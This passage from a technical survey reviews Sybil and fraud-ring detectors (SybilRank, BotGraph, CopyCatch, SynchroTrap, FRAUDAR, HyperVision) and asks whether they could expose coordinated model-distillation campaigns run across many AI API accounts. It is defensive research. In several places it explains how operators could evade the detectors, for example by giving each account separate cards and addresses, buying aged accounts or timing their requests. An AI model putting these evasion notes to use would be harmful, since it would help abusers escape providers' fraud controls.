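| Sybil with the attack edge | 3 | 54 | 18 |
| Two other Sybils | 3 | 16 each | 5.3 |
| Last Sybil | 2 | 12 | 6 |

After four rounds, every honest account ranks above every Sybil. The rounds have to stop early because after more than 50, trust has spread evenly over the links and every account has about 27 units per friend, which makes the ranking useless. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends keeps an account from ranking higher just because it has many links, and it protects honest users who have few.

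SybilRank assumes that the seeds are honest, that there are few attack edges, and that the honest users form one well-connected region, where the endpoint of a random walk of about log n steps barely depends on where it started. If the g attack edges also fall at random, at most O(g log n) Sybils rank above honest users. This bound omits a constant factor, so it doesn't give an exact count, but it does mean that an operator gains nothing by creating more Sybils without adding attack edges.

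### The test at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the complete August 2011 friendship graph of Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. The graph had about 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. They found 25 large communities and inspected about 100 accounts in total to find seeds. They also removed the links of accounts with extremely many friends, and they set aside very new accounts because a new user has few friends and looks like a Sybil.

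Inspectors then checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of those in the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% of those in the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected because of user reports were fake. By the paper's estimate, staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with the ranking, but would need 10,300 hours with user reports.

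This is good evidence of precision on a real network. Recall is unknown because Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential. Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attributed this to fakes that had befriended many real users.

SybilRank did much worse in a later test at Tuenti. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, found that only 43% of the 20,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. Their own method reached 95% by giving less weight to the links of users who seemed likely to accept strangers' requests. Tuenti may already have removed the fake accounts that were easy to detect, or operators may have become better at befriending real users.

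Boshmaf and colleagues report that an attacker could also buy links between fake accounts and 1,000 users for $26 or less. At SybilLimit's rate of ten Sybils per attack edge, 2,000 links, costing about $52, would be enough to hide 20,000 accounts.

### Sybils without Sybil friends

For *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) were given access to the logs and banned accounts of Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. They first compared 1,000 confirmed Sybils with 1,000 ordinary users. The Sybils sent many more friend requests, and strangers accepted 26% of them, compared with 79% for ordinary users' requests. The Sybils' friends also rarely knew one another. The researchers built a detector from these differences, and Renren used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. They then examined the friendships of these accounts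 and of about 560,000 others that Renren had caught by other means.

Only 20% of the Sybils had any Sybil friends. Most of those that did belonged to a single component of 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to honest users, about 73 times as many. In a sample of 1,000 accounts from this component, the links to other Sybils appeared at random points in each account's history, which suggests that the operators had not planned them. The operators' software looked for popular users to befriend, and successful Sybils are popular, so it could select other Sybils.

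The sample may exaggerate how isolated Sybils are. The new detector was more likely to flag accounts whose friends did not know each other, so it probably missed some tightly knit groups, if there were any. But it supplied only about 15% of the accounts, and the number of attack edges is a bigger problem for SybilRank than the lack of friendships between Sybils. If every Sybil has at least one honest friend, there are at least as many attack edges as Sybils, so a limit of several Sybils per attack edge doesn't exclude any of them.

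Cao and colleagues reply that Tuenti was invitation-only, so every fake account there began with a link to its inviter. They also found that Tuenti's Sybils were densely connected to each other. The two studies could both be right about their own networks. If so, a detector's success depends partly on how the platform lets people join.

### Honest users who look like Sybils

Viswanath and colleagues compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods, and found that all four in effect rank accounts by how well they connect to a trusted one. In an artificial network with two groups of 256 accounts, the methods agreed closely on which 256 accounts to rank highest, mostly the trusted account's own group, but agreed on little else. Picking out such a group is *community detection*, the search for groups with many links inside and few leading out. An ordinary community-detection algorithm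 found Sybils about as well as the specialised methods.

Sybil detection based on trust between users can't tell a group of Sybils from a group of honest strangers. Across eight real networks, the methods tended to do worse where community structure was stronger (its correlation with AUC was −0.81). In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the AUC fell below 0.5 when the attacker could place its links close to the trusted account, which means the methods usually ranked a Sybil as more trustworthy than an honest student.

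SybilRank, which came two years later, partly solves this by placing seeds in every large community. This improved its accuracy in simulations with five communities, though attack edges close to a seed still reduced it. A company with 25 large communities can inspect a few accounts in each, but this would be much harder with 100,000 small ones.

### What happens without friendships?

Without friendships, an AI provider has only the edges it infers from shared resources. A friendship is evidence that an honest person accepted the account, but two accounts can share a payment card without anyone accepting either of them, and the shared card is evidence that one person may control both.

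The honest region therefore isn't well connected. In the earlier example, with a threshold of five shared addresses, chance edges touched at most about 280 of the million innocent accounts, while the campaign's accounts were densely linked and formed the best-connected part of the graph. Trust placed on honest seeds would have almost no edges to spread along, so SybilRank would give almost every innocent customer the lowest possible score.

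The provider could keep weaker edges, such as any shared address, to connect more of its customers. But then attack edges take almost no effort to create. An operator that routes one account through a VPN exit that 1,000 other customers use gains 1,000 attack edges.

In *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016) ran into the same obstacle with Tor, an anonymity network that passes traffic through relays run by volunteers. They concluded that defences based on social graphs don't work there because the relay operators have no existing trust relationships. They considered creating such relationships, for example by linking relays to social media accounts, but expected this to alienate the volunteers. Many businesses would probably be just as reluctant to vouch for each other to an AI provider.

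Newer social-network methods have the same problem because they rely on friend requests, which API customers neither send nor accept. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports an AUC above 0.9 on new Facebook users who had sent only a few friend requests, but the method depends on how the recipients responded. Íntegro depends on identifying which honest users tend to accept requests from fake accounts.

### Could invitations or payment histories replace friendships?

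An administrator's invitation to a colleague to join their company's API organisation does involve consent. But such invitations mostly stay within one company, so the graph would consist of many small islands, each needing its own seed. Customers who work alone would have no links. An operator can also set up an organisation and invite its own accounts, and the resulting island would look like any other.

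Invitations between customers would connect more of them, but Yu and colleagues describe a drawback of judging accounts by who introduced them. An honest participant who introduces many other honest ones, directly or indirectly, is hard to distinguish from an attacker. A consultant who sets up accounts for 40 clients would have this problem.

A long record of paid invoices is better evidence for choosing a trusted seed. A company that has paid for three years and has a public business is unlikely to be a front for a distillation campaign. However, new customers, whom the provider most needs to assess, have no payment history. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) also warns that Sybils can behave well at first and attack later. Operators who don't want to wait may be able to buy older accounts, much as spammers could in February 2010, when 1.5 million fake or compromised Facebook accounts were reportedly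 on sale. An operator who uses a stolen API key also benefits from its owner's good history.

Only one of SybilRank's three assumptions, the availability of honest seeds, transfers easily. A provider can vet a few hundred large customers, but it has no graph that would let it infer much about other customers' honesty from theirs.

### Making each account cost more

Douceur's first result is also useful in reverse. If every identity requires a certain amount of a scarce resource, an attacker can have only as many identities as its share of that resource allows. Suppose a provider charged $10 for each new account. The 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case would have cost $250,000, or less than a cent per exchange, which wouldn't deter a large company. An operator who sent only four requests per account would pay $2.50 per request. The fee would push operators towards fewer, busier accounts, which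 are easier to catch with a limit on volume.

A $10 prepayment that customers can spend on requests would deter the operator less than a fee would, because the operator meant to buy requests anyway. But a fee also burdens students and small developers, and a reseller can spread it over many customers.

Checks at sign-up have the weakness that Douceur found in tests that don't happen simultaneously. A person who has passed an identity check for one account can pass another, unless the provider recognises them. Mohaisen and Kim (2013) add in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* that attackers can get around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out software, by posting them on their own websites for visitors to solve. A recurring cost is harder to avoid because the operator has to pay it for all its accounts at once.

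Tor combines several such costs. Winter and colleagues report that it accepts at most two relays per network address and waits seven days before marking a relay as stable. The wait makes Sybils more expensive and gives Tor's developers time to find suspicious relays before they can attack. An AI provider could similarly raise a new account's usage limit in stages. An operator could still register accounts months ahead, but would have to maintain them all until then.

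### Spreading suspicion from known accounts

A provider can also use SybilRank's calculation to spread suspicion from accounts it has banned along shared resources. This suits the account graph better than spreading trust, because a shared card is a reason to suspect common control.

Suppose a banned account used one card and one VPN address. The provider gives the account one unit of suspicion, passes half to the card and half to the address, and then splits each half equally among the accounts that used that card or address. If four accounts have used the card and 1,000 have used the address, sharing the card adds 0.125 to an account's suspicion and sharing the address adds 0.0005. The card therefore counts 250 times as much, without anyone setting the weights by hand. The provider has to stop after a few rounds, because suspicion eventually spreads over the whole connected component and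 no longer depends on where it began.

Dividing each score by the number of links is riskier here than in SybilRank, where a Sybil with more links needs more trust to reach the same rank. An operator could lower an account's suspicion score by having it use dozens of extra addresses. Stolen cards are also a problem, because suspicion passes from the campaign to the card's owner if the owner has an API account too. Cao and colleagues meant their ranking to guide human inspectors, not to trigger automatic suspensions, and that seems just as sensible here.

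This could help against a reseller that replaces banned accounts within hours, if the new accounts reuse any of the old cards or devices. The provider could also spread trust from vetted customers and compare the two scores. Viswanath and colleagues make a similar suggestion for social networks, that knowing a Sybil or an honest user in each community would help an algorithm tell the communities apart.

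However, every seed is a label. Tuenti inspected only about 100 of 11 million accounts, but somebody still had to decide that the chosen seeds were honest. A banned account is an even stronger label because it is a confirmed example of the attack. Spreading suspicion from banned accounts can therefore find more abuse once some has been found, but it can't find the first case. A campaign with no direct or indirect link to a banned account gets a score of zero, however closely its own accounts are linked.

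## Do fraud-ring detectors based on shared behaviour transfer?

Methods that spread suspicion from known accounts need a campaign that somebody has already caught. Webmail services, social networks and online shops also use detectors that search for groups of closely linked accounts and don't need a known account to start from. Accounts, machines and time all cost money, so fraud rings tend to reuse them. The detectors exploit this reuse, which leaves a ring's accounts with far more in common than strangers' accounts would have.

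### Shared addresses at Hotmail

In the summer of 2007, spammers began using *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers, to register millions of free email accounts. Each account sent only a few spam messages, so it was hard to tell from an ordinary user's. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that linked such accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, through the network addresses they logged in from.

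On a typical day, the spammers had about 50 times as many accounts as working machines, so many accounts had to share a machine. Hijacked computers also go offline unpredictably, so the accounts kept moving to new ones. Over a month, two accounts run by the same spammer would often share several IP addresses. BotGraph links two accounts with an edge weighted by the number of addresses they share. It counts all addresses in one *autonomous system*, a network run by one organisation such as an internet provider, as a single address. People who live near each other may share many of their provider's addresses, but they rarely share addresses in several unrelated networks.

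BotGraph then looks for large connected components, relying on a result about random graphs. Suppose each pair of n accounts has an edge with probability p, so an account averages about d = n × p edges. If d is below 1, the largest component almost certainly has only on the order of log n accounts, but if d is above 1, a *giant component* with a sizeable share of all the accounts almost certainly appears.

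The earlier example of a million accounts and a campaign of 1,000 shows how this could help an AI provider. If an edge requires three shared addresses, the innocent accounts have 3.8 million chance edges, d is 7.6, and nearly all of them form one giant component. If an edge requires four, the chance edges drop to 28,000 and d to 0.056, so most of these edges join isolated pairs. The campaign's accounts still have about 122 edges each and stay connected. About 55 innocent accounts would have an edge to the campaign by chance, so flagging the whole component would give a precision of about 95%, even though nearly a third of the graph's edges are false. A provider that looks for components can therefore use a looser threshold than one that needs each edge to be right. As before, this assumes that all addresses are equally popular.

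No single threshold suits every spammer, so BotGraph first links accounts that share at least two networks, then raises that number step by step, splitting each component until the pieces have fewer than 100 accounts. It then discards any component in which fewer than 80% of the accounts sent more than three emails a day. Across Hotmail, fewer than 10% of accounts sent that many. This check is necessary because people who travel with mobile devices also form components. An AI provider would need a comparable sign of misuse, such as accounts that constantly reach their usage limits.

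Zhao and colleagues ran BotGraph on two months of logs, from June 2007 and January 2008, covering more than 500 million users. It found 26 million spam accounts. A simpler part of the system, which detected sudden bursts of sign-ups from one address, found about 21 million of them. The graph found about 11 million, including some that the sign-up monitor had also found. Among known spammers who had logged in from at least two networks, the graph detected 77% in the first month and 86% in the second.

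Zhao and colleagues put the false-positive rate at 0.44%. Nearly every group used a template for its account names, such as a letter followed by a long random string, and they counted flagged accounts that did not fit their group's template as false positives. Because the 0.44% is a share of flagged accounts rather than of innocent ones, it corresponds to a precision of about 99.6%.

### Lockstep likes on Facebook

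*Lockstep behaviour* means that many accounts do the same things at nearly the same times. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looked for it among Facebook users who "like" pages, the public profiles of businesses and other organisations. People who sell likes control a limited number of accounts, so they use the same ones for many customers.

CopyCatch treats a group as suspicious if at least n accounts have liked the same m pages and, for each page, did so within the same fixed-length time window. Each page has its own window, so CopyCatch can detect a ring that promotes one page in January and another in July as easily as one that promotes both in the same week. A relaxed version requires each account to match only a set share of the pages, such as 90%.

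CopyCatch looks for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times. No known method finds all such groups quickly in a large graph, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen likes. It collects the accounts that liked a page at about the same time and checks what else they liked together. It then adjusts the time windows and the set of pages, collects the accounts that match, and repeats. Facebook runs many of these searches in parallel.

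Beutel and colleagues also calculate how much a ring could do without being caught. Their example uses limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. If an operator with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 pages at once, all 1,000 accounts can like the first four pages, but only 19 of them can like the other 96. That makes 5,824 likes instead of 100,000, and afterwards each page can gain fewer than 20 likes a week. The calculation assumes CopyCatch finds every group that breaks the limits.

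In an artificial network with 410 million likes, a single run of the detector had trouble finding planted attacks that only just met the definition of an attack. It caught nearly all the accounts in larger attacks and flagged no innocent accounts.

Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found that all had obtained their likes by deceit. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that even if one cluster in eight were innocent, it would contain no innocent clusters about 5% of the time. In 17 of the clusters, the likes came from real people's accounts, through malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. A hijacked account has an honest history and real friends, so lockstep behaviour may be the only sign of misuse. Much the same is true of an API account whose key has been stolen.

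### Repeated actions at Facebook and Instagram

CopyCatch relies on the fact that a user can like a page only once. If users can repeat an action, as with logins, its computing cost grows exponentially with the number of repetitions. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, which avoids this problem. (Cao had earlier designed SybilRank.)

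SynchroTrap records every action as an account, a time and a *constraint*. The constraint can be the action's target, such as a page, or a resource behind it, such as a network address. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of the two accounts is the *Jaccard similarity*:

matched actions / (actions of the first + actions of the second − matched actions).

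If one account has ten actions, another has eight, and six match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. SynchroTrap draws an edge between two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which Facebook keeps secret, and then finds the connected components. Facebook's security team ignored components with fewer than 200 accounts, because almost every account in the larger ones turned out to be malicious.

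These are the results for August 2013:

| Action | Constraint | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in inspected samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

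The photo and login results are the most relevant to an AI provider, because in those cases SynchroTrap did not need the accounts to share a target. Facebook's other defences had missed 552,000 of the 564,000 accounts SynchroTrap found through logins. Recall is unknown because the security team inspected only accounts SynchroTrap had flagged.

Cao and colleagues also checked where SybilRank would have ranked the accounts SynchroTrap found. Only about 40% of those found through logins were at the bottom of the ranking, and only about 15% in each of the other applications checked. Some were near the top, probably because attackers like to send spam from accounts with many friends. A detector based on trust would therefore have missed many of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

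Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even if an attacker has unlimited accounts, because accounts that share an address have to be active at different times to avoid matching. However, the limit they derive for one address is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detection period. A week has 168 one-hour windows, which gives about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the limit is too high to constrain attackers in practice. Money and deadlines do constrain them. Cao and colleagues point out that buyers want a certain number of followers within a certain number of days, and that rented machines cost money for as long as they run.

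### The densest group in the graph

Accounts that sell followers or reviews often add *camouflage*, links to popular people or products that make them look like ordinary users. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector that camouflage cannot mislead in this way. It searches a bipartite graph of accounts and objects for a *dense subgraph*, a set of nodes with many more edges among them than its size would lead one to expect. The score of a set S is

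g(S) = f(S) / |S|,

where f(S) is the total weight of the edges inside S and |S| is the number of nodes in S, counting both accounts and objects. A provider can also add weight for nodes that it already suspects.

Suppose that ten accounts each use the same five payment cards, and that every edge has a weight of 1. The group has 50 edges on 15 nodes, a density of 3.3. If each account has its own card instead, there are ten edges on 20 nodes and the density is 0.5. Any ten customers with one card each have the same density, so density does not distinguish the group from them. Sharing a single card raises the density only a little, because k accounts on one card have a density of k / (k + 1), which stays below 1 however large k is. A group scores high only if its accounts share several resources.

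A large graph has too many subsets to check one by one, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose edges have the least total weight. It returns the densest set of nodes that remained at any step. If 1,000 ordinary customers with one card each are added to the ring of ten, the graph has 1,050 edges on 2,015 nodes, a density of 0.52. The ordinary customers and their cards have only one edge each, so FRAUDAR removes them first, and the density rises to 3.3 when only the ring is left. Removing one of the ring's accounts leaves 45 edges on 14 nodes, a density of 3.2, and the density keeps falling from there, so FRAUDAR returns the ring.

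The set it returns is always at least half as dense as the densest set in the graph. The proof is short:

1. Call the highest possible density g*. In the densest set, every node's edges must have a total weight of at least g*, because removing a node with less would leave an even denser set.
2. Consider the moment just before FRAUDAR removes the first node of that set. The rest of the set is still there, so this node's edges still weigh at least g*.
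3. FRAUDAR always removes the weakest node, so the edges of every other remaining node weigh at least g* too.
4. Adding up the nodes counts each edge twice, once at each end. The total edge weight is therefore at least g* / 2 times the number of nodes, which means that the density at that moment is at least g* / 2.

Edges to popular objects should get less weight, since many unrelated people follow the same singer. Hooi and colleagues give an edge a weight of 1 / log(d + 5), where d is the number of accounts linked to the object. With natural logarithms, an edge to a card with ten accounts weighs 0.37 and an edge to a VPN address with 1,000 accounts weighs 0.14. The weight has to fall more slowly than 1 / d, because at 1 / d an object with a single edge would contribute as much in total as one with a thousand.

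Camouflage doesn't lower a ring's score, because the score counts only edges inside the set. If each of the ten accounts also uses 20 popular addresses, the 200 new edges all lead out of the set, which still has 50 edges on 15 nodes. The weights of those 50 edges don't change either, because they depend on how many accounts use each card. If they depended on how many resources each account uses, the ring could lower its score by using more.

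Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on Amazon reviews by planting 200 fake reviewers and 200 products among 2,000 of each. FRAUDAR's F1 was above 0.95 once at least 4% of the possible pairings between the planted reviewers and products had a review, whether or not the ring used camouflage or hijacked accounts. A competing method reached 0.9 only without camouflage and with that share above 6%.

FRAUDAR also found a suspicious block in a 2009 Twitter graph with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. The block contained 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of all possible follows to the same 4,313 others. People who didn't know which accounts came from the block judged 57% of the sampled followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The figure was 12% for randomly chosen accounts outside the block and 25% for accounts with similar numbers of followers. The block was clearly suspicious,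 but these results are much weaker evidence of precision than SynchroTrap's.

Hooi and colleagues warn that FRAUDAR is unlikely to find a ring that is much less dense than the densest normal group. This would be a problem for an AI provider. If a company's 100 developers each have an account and all use the same 20 gateway addresses, the accounts and addresses form a graph with 2,000 edges and 120 nodes, a density of 16.7. That is five times the density of the ring with five cards. With the logarithmic weights, the company's score is still about three times the ring's. FRAUDAR would return the company first, and its guarantee would rule out only groups more than twice as dense as the set it found. The provider could remove the company and search again, or analyse cards and addresses separately.

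### When every request has the same target

Facebook has millions of pages, so it is suspicious if the same 20 people like the same five obscure ones within a week. But requests to an AI model all go to the same service. In a graph that linked every account to the model, any k accounts together with the model would have a density of k / (k + 1), which rises with k, so the densest set would be the entire customer base. With a single target, CopyCatch would flag any 20 customers who sent requests in the same hour.

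A provider can link accounts through something other than a page, but those edges won't have entirely the same meaning. A fake like is both an edge to the customer's page and the product the customer pays for, so a detector that limits the edges also limits the fraud. On TripAdvisor data, for example, FRAUDAR would be certain to find 50 accounts that had posted at least 2% of their 5,000 possible reviews of 100 products, so that ring could safely post only about 100 fake reviews.

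API accounts end up linked only because the operator is saving money. An operator who gives every account its own card gets the same answers from the model. In the ten-account example, five more cards lower the density from 3.3 to 0.5. FRAUDAR's resistance to camouflage doesn't help when a ring avoids links, because it only protects against links that the ring adds.

### A shared resource as the target

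The simplest approach is to look for accounts that share a card, an address or a device. SynchroTrap's results for logins are the best evidence that this can work. An AI provider could record each request as an account, a time and a network address, then use the same method almost unchanged. The method doesn't require the operator to have very few addresses. The two million accounts that SynchroTrap found across all five applications had used about 1.2 million addresses in total.

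For cards, FRAUDAR seems more suitable, because a careful operator might avoid putting many accounts on any one card. Suppose that 1,000 accounts each use three cards from a pool of 500. Each card is on only six accounts, which might pass for a small business. The group has 3,000 edges and 1,500 nodes, a density of 2 edges per node, while customers who each use one card of their own have a density of 0.5. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and FRAUDAR could have found them if they shared several in overlapping combinations. If each group of accounts had only one card in common, counting the accounts on each card would have worked better.

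BotGraph needs more changes. To save computing time, it ignores every account that logs in from only one autonomous system, which cut the number of Hotmail users it had to analyse from 500 million to 70 million. A customer's server may stay in one cloud company's network for years, so an AI provider that did the same would ignore many customers and miss any campaign that ran in a single cloud. Zhao and colleagues foresaw that spammers might tie each account to one network, but thought this would be too inefficient because botnet machines come and go. Rented servers are far more stable than botnet machines. The provider could count smaller blocks of addresses instead, as the paper suggests, but unrelated customers of the same cloud company often share those blocks too.

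With that change, BotGraph could probably find accounts with correlated addresses like those Anthropic reported, if each pair of accounts shared several addresses. It might also find a reseller's pool of 20,000 accounts, since the reseller has a financial reason to reuse machines. The minimum sizes, 100 accounts for BotGraph and 200 for SynchroTrap at Facebook, would exclude small campaigns like those in Lee's simulation, which had about twelve accounts each. A provider could lower the minimum, but it would then have to sort through many more families, offices and project teams.

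None of the three systems would link accounts that each had their own card, device and address. SynchroTrap could still catch accounts with stolen cards if they sent requests through the same addresses at the same times.

### A time slot as the target

If accounts share no resources, the provider can compare them by time alone. Two accounts match whenever both are active in the same time slot, and SynchroTrap's similarity measure still applies. Suppose one scheduler runs two accounts, each active in 300 of a month's 720 hours. If both are active in 270 hours, at least one is active in 330, so their similarity is 270 / 330, or 0.82. For two unrelated accounts, each active for 300 hours at random times, it would be about 0.26.

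But real customers don't choose their hours at random. Suppose two developers in the same time zone are each active in 160 of the month's 176 working hours. Both are active in at least 144 of the same hours, or about 145 if each one's idle hours are random. Their similarity is then about 0.83, slightly higher than the campaign's. Two services that run day and night have a similarity of 1.

Shorter slots, such as one minute, help. If each developer sends requests in 3,000 of the 10,560 working minutes, at random times within the working day, their similarity falls to about 0.17, while accounts that start and stop together can stay highly similar. The synchronised traffic that Anthropic saw from DeepSeek's accounts might well stand out with one-minute slots. But many ordinary programs also run at fixed times, such as midnight or the start of an hour. A software product that runs a nightly report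 with each user's own API key could make thousands of innocent accounts send requests at the same time.

SynchroTrap's constraint can combine several attributes, which would make such coincidences rarer. A provider might match two requests only if they fall in the same minute and share the same client software, model version and output template. This would prevent most matches between unrelated developers, though unrelated users of the same product would still match. Accounts that take turns sending requests would go undetected with or without the extra attributes.

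CopyCatch needs actions that an account can do only once. An AI provider has a few of these, such as an account's first request to each new model. One quick switch like MiniMax's is weak evidence, but a group of accounts that all switched in the same hour after each of three releases would be much more suspicious. Suppose 1% of a million customers switch in the same hour as the group each time. If their timing is independent between releases, only about one of them would match all three times. Real early adopters are less independent than this, so more of them would match by chance. The campaign's accounts would also have to survive three releases, which is unlikely if the provider bans them regularly.

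Detectors can also use timing alongside density. *HoloScope* (2017) describes a detector that looks for dense groups whose activity suddenly spikes. FRAUDAR ignores these spikes. On data from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, HoloScope's detector achieved a higher F1 than the competing detectors. For an AI provider, twenty accounts sharing three payment cards would be more suspicious if they all appeared in one day than if they accumulated over three years.

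All of these methods need enough activity from each account to compare it with others. The accounts that SynchroTrap found averaged at least 24 recorded actions in the month, and those that liked pages averaged nearly 500. At the peak of the campaign against OpenAI, accounts averaged four suspicious prompts each in two days. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SynchroTrap can miss short bursts, which Facebook left to its other defences.

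### A cluster of similar prompts as the target

A provider that reads prompts can group similar ones and treat each group like a Facebook page, which again gives CopyCatch and FRAUDAR many targets. CopyCatch could look for accounts that work through the same series of topics in the same weeks. FRAUDAR could find accounts that have many groups in common, even if they also sent harmless prompts as camouflage. An edge between an account and a group regains some of its original meaning, because a distiller who wants answers on a subject has to ask about it.

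These systems might catch the repetitive prompts on a few subjects that Anthropic reported in February from all three campaigns. But if the prompts that fitted OpenAI's extraction pattern all formed one group, the 4,000 accounts that sent them would have a density just below 1, so FRAUDAR would add little to a simple list of those accounts. The same is true of the campaign with 151 million exchanges. Khilar, citing Anthropic's September report, says that it used more than 3,500 accounts, which were linked because they all sent one fixed prompt.

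FRAUDAR caught at most 1% of Khilar's simulated campaigns, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, when its only evidence was the accounts' queries. This fits the warning from Hooi and colleagues about dense normal groups, since ordinary users also ask about the same things at the same time. Better ways of grouping prompts might still improve the result.

### Could a distorted total reveal the group?

One newer approach starts with an outcome rather than links between accounts. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first compare a product's ratings in a given period with its usual ratings, without looking at who wrote them. They score each period by how far its ratings depart from what chance would produce. They then add up the scores of the periods in which each account took part, so an account that is repeatedly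 active when ratings are distorted gets a high total. Because a period's score can be negative, activity alone doesn't make an account suspicious.

One study tested two methods for detecting coordinated accounts by planting fake accounts in historical Amazon reviews. One method used distorted ratings, and the other used repeated joint activity. In a test with two kinds of coordination, the better method had an AUC of 0.750, and simply combining the two methods raised it to 0.874.

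A large campaign might distort an AI provider's own statistics, such as the share of requests that use a particular output template or go to a new model, even though the provider has no ratings to distort and a distiller isn't trying to change any public number. The provider could look for hours when these figures are unusual and then check which accounts are repeatedly active during those hours.

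This would work only if the operator reused accounts. When Guo and colleagues spread the same planted reviews over more accounts, the AUC fell from 0.797 to 0.500, which is no better than chance. The method could suit an operation like the Alibaba campaign, with 1,150 requests per account, but it would have almost nothing to accumulate from an account that sends four requests and never returns.

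## Would label-free detectors built for encrypted traffic work on API logs?

Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so a company that monitors a network can see which machines communicate, when and how much, but not what they send. Researchers have built detectors that find attacks from this metadata alone, some without labelled examples. An AI provider has similar metadata about its accounts, so these detectors seem like good candidates for finding coordinated misuse.

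*Detecting Unknown Encrypted Malicious Traffic in Real Time* (Fu, Li and Xu, 2023) describes HyperVision, one of the most ambitious of these detectors. Internet traffic travels in *packets*, small blocks of data that carry the addresses of their sender and receiver. A *flow* is the packets exchanged between two network endpoints in one connection. A single malicious flow can look just like an innocent one. For example, a hijacked computer that sends spam connects to a mail server much as any other computer does, but it connects to far more mail servers. HyperVision looks for such differences in the pattern of flows.

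### How HyperVision builds its graph

In HyperVision's graph, nodes are network addresses and edges are flows. One edge for every flow would make the graph too dense to analyse in real time, so HyperVision treats short and long flows differently. By default, a flow is long if it has more than 15 packets. In a sample of traffic from January 2020, long flows made up 2.4% of flows but carried 94% of the packets.

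HyperVision merges about 20 or more short flows into one edge if they use the same protocols and share a source or destination address. The edge keeps the packet lengths and timing of only one flow, because such flows tend to be nearly identical. A thousand attempts to guess a server's password can become a single edge. In the 2020 sample, merging removed about 94% of both the nodes and the edges.

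Each long flow gets its own edge, which stores histograms instead of a full list of packets. One histogram counts packets by length in 10-byte bins, and another counts the gaps between packets in 1-millisecond bins. Most packets in a long flow are similar, so their lengths filled only 11 bins on average.

### From the graph to an alarm

HyperVision then narrows the graph down in four steps:

1. It splits the graph into connected components and describes each one by five totals, such as its number of long flows and the bytes they carried. It groups similar components and keeps the 1% that lie furthest from the centre of any group. It labels everything in the other components as benign.
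2. In the components that remain, it groups edges with similar surroundings, measured for example by how many edges meet at each end. One edge then represents each group. This is *pre-clustering*.
3. It finds a *vertex cover*, a set of nodes that touches every edge, and makes it as small as possible. If 300 infected computers all contact one command server, the server alone covers all 300 edges. Fu and colleagues call the chosen nodes critical vertices.
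4. At each critical vertex, it sorts the edges into ten clusters with *K-means*, an algorithm that places a given number of centres so that the data points lie as close to them as possible. It then gives every edge a score, the *loss*, and raises an alarm if the loss is above a threshold.

The loss has three terms:

loss = α × distance − β × time range + γ × log₂(flows + 1).

The distance is measured from the edge to the nearest K-means centre. The time range is how long the edge's pre-cluster lasted, and the number of flows is the number in that pre-cluster. Fu and colleagues recommend α = 0.1, β = 0.5, γ = 1.7 and a threshold of 10.

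If time is in seconds and we ignore the distance for now, a thousand similar flows within two seconds score 16.9 − 1 = 15.9 and raise an alarm. The same flows spread over 20 seconds score 6.9 and don't raise one. Doubling the number of flows adds 1.7 points, but spreading them over another 3.4 seconds takes those points away.

The distance is the only term that measures how unusual an edge is, and it has the smallest weight. If K-means uses features scaled to between 0 and 1, as the pre-clustering does, the distance adds less than half a point. The final score would then depend almost entirely on how many similar flows there are and how quickly they arrive.

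### How well did it work?

Fu and colleagues tested HyperVision on 92 datasets, 80 of them new. The datasets included 48 attacks with encrypted traffic. They report an AUC of at least 0.92 and an F1 of at least 0.86. Across the new datasets, the average AUC was 0.988 and the average F1 was 0.960. On 44 of the new datasets, none of five competing detectors reached an F1 of 0.80.

For the new datasets, Fu and colleagues produced attacks on more than 1,500 rented cloud machines and replayed them together with real traffic from an internet backbone in Tokyo. The encrypted attacks took up less than 1% of the bandwidth. Before the tests, they removed attacks with obvious patterns from the Tokyo traffic, such as scans of more than a tenth of all IPv4 addresses. This made the labels more reliable, but a detector on a live network would have to handle unfiltered traffic.

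HyperVision runs without labels, but Fu and colleagues used labels to tune it. They split the datasets into four parts, chose the settings on one part, tested on the other three, and repeated this for each part. Changing the thresholds lowered accuracy by at most 5.2%, so the tuning may not have mattered much for these attacks. A provider with no confirmed campaigns couldn't tune its settings this way.

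The timing of the tests may have helped more. Each replay lasted 45 seconds, and the attack started after about 34. A group of attack flows could therefore last at most about 11 seconds, while a group of ordinary flows could last the full 45. If the loss measures time in seconds, this difference alone could change the score by up to 17 points, and the threshold is 10.

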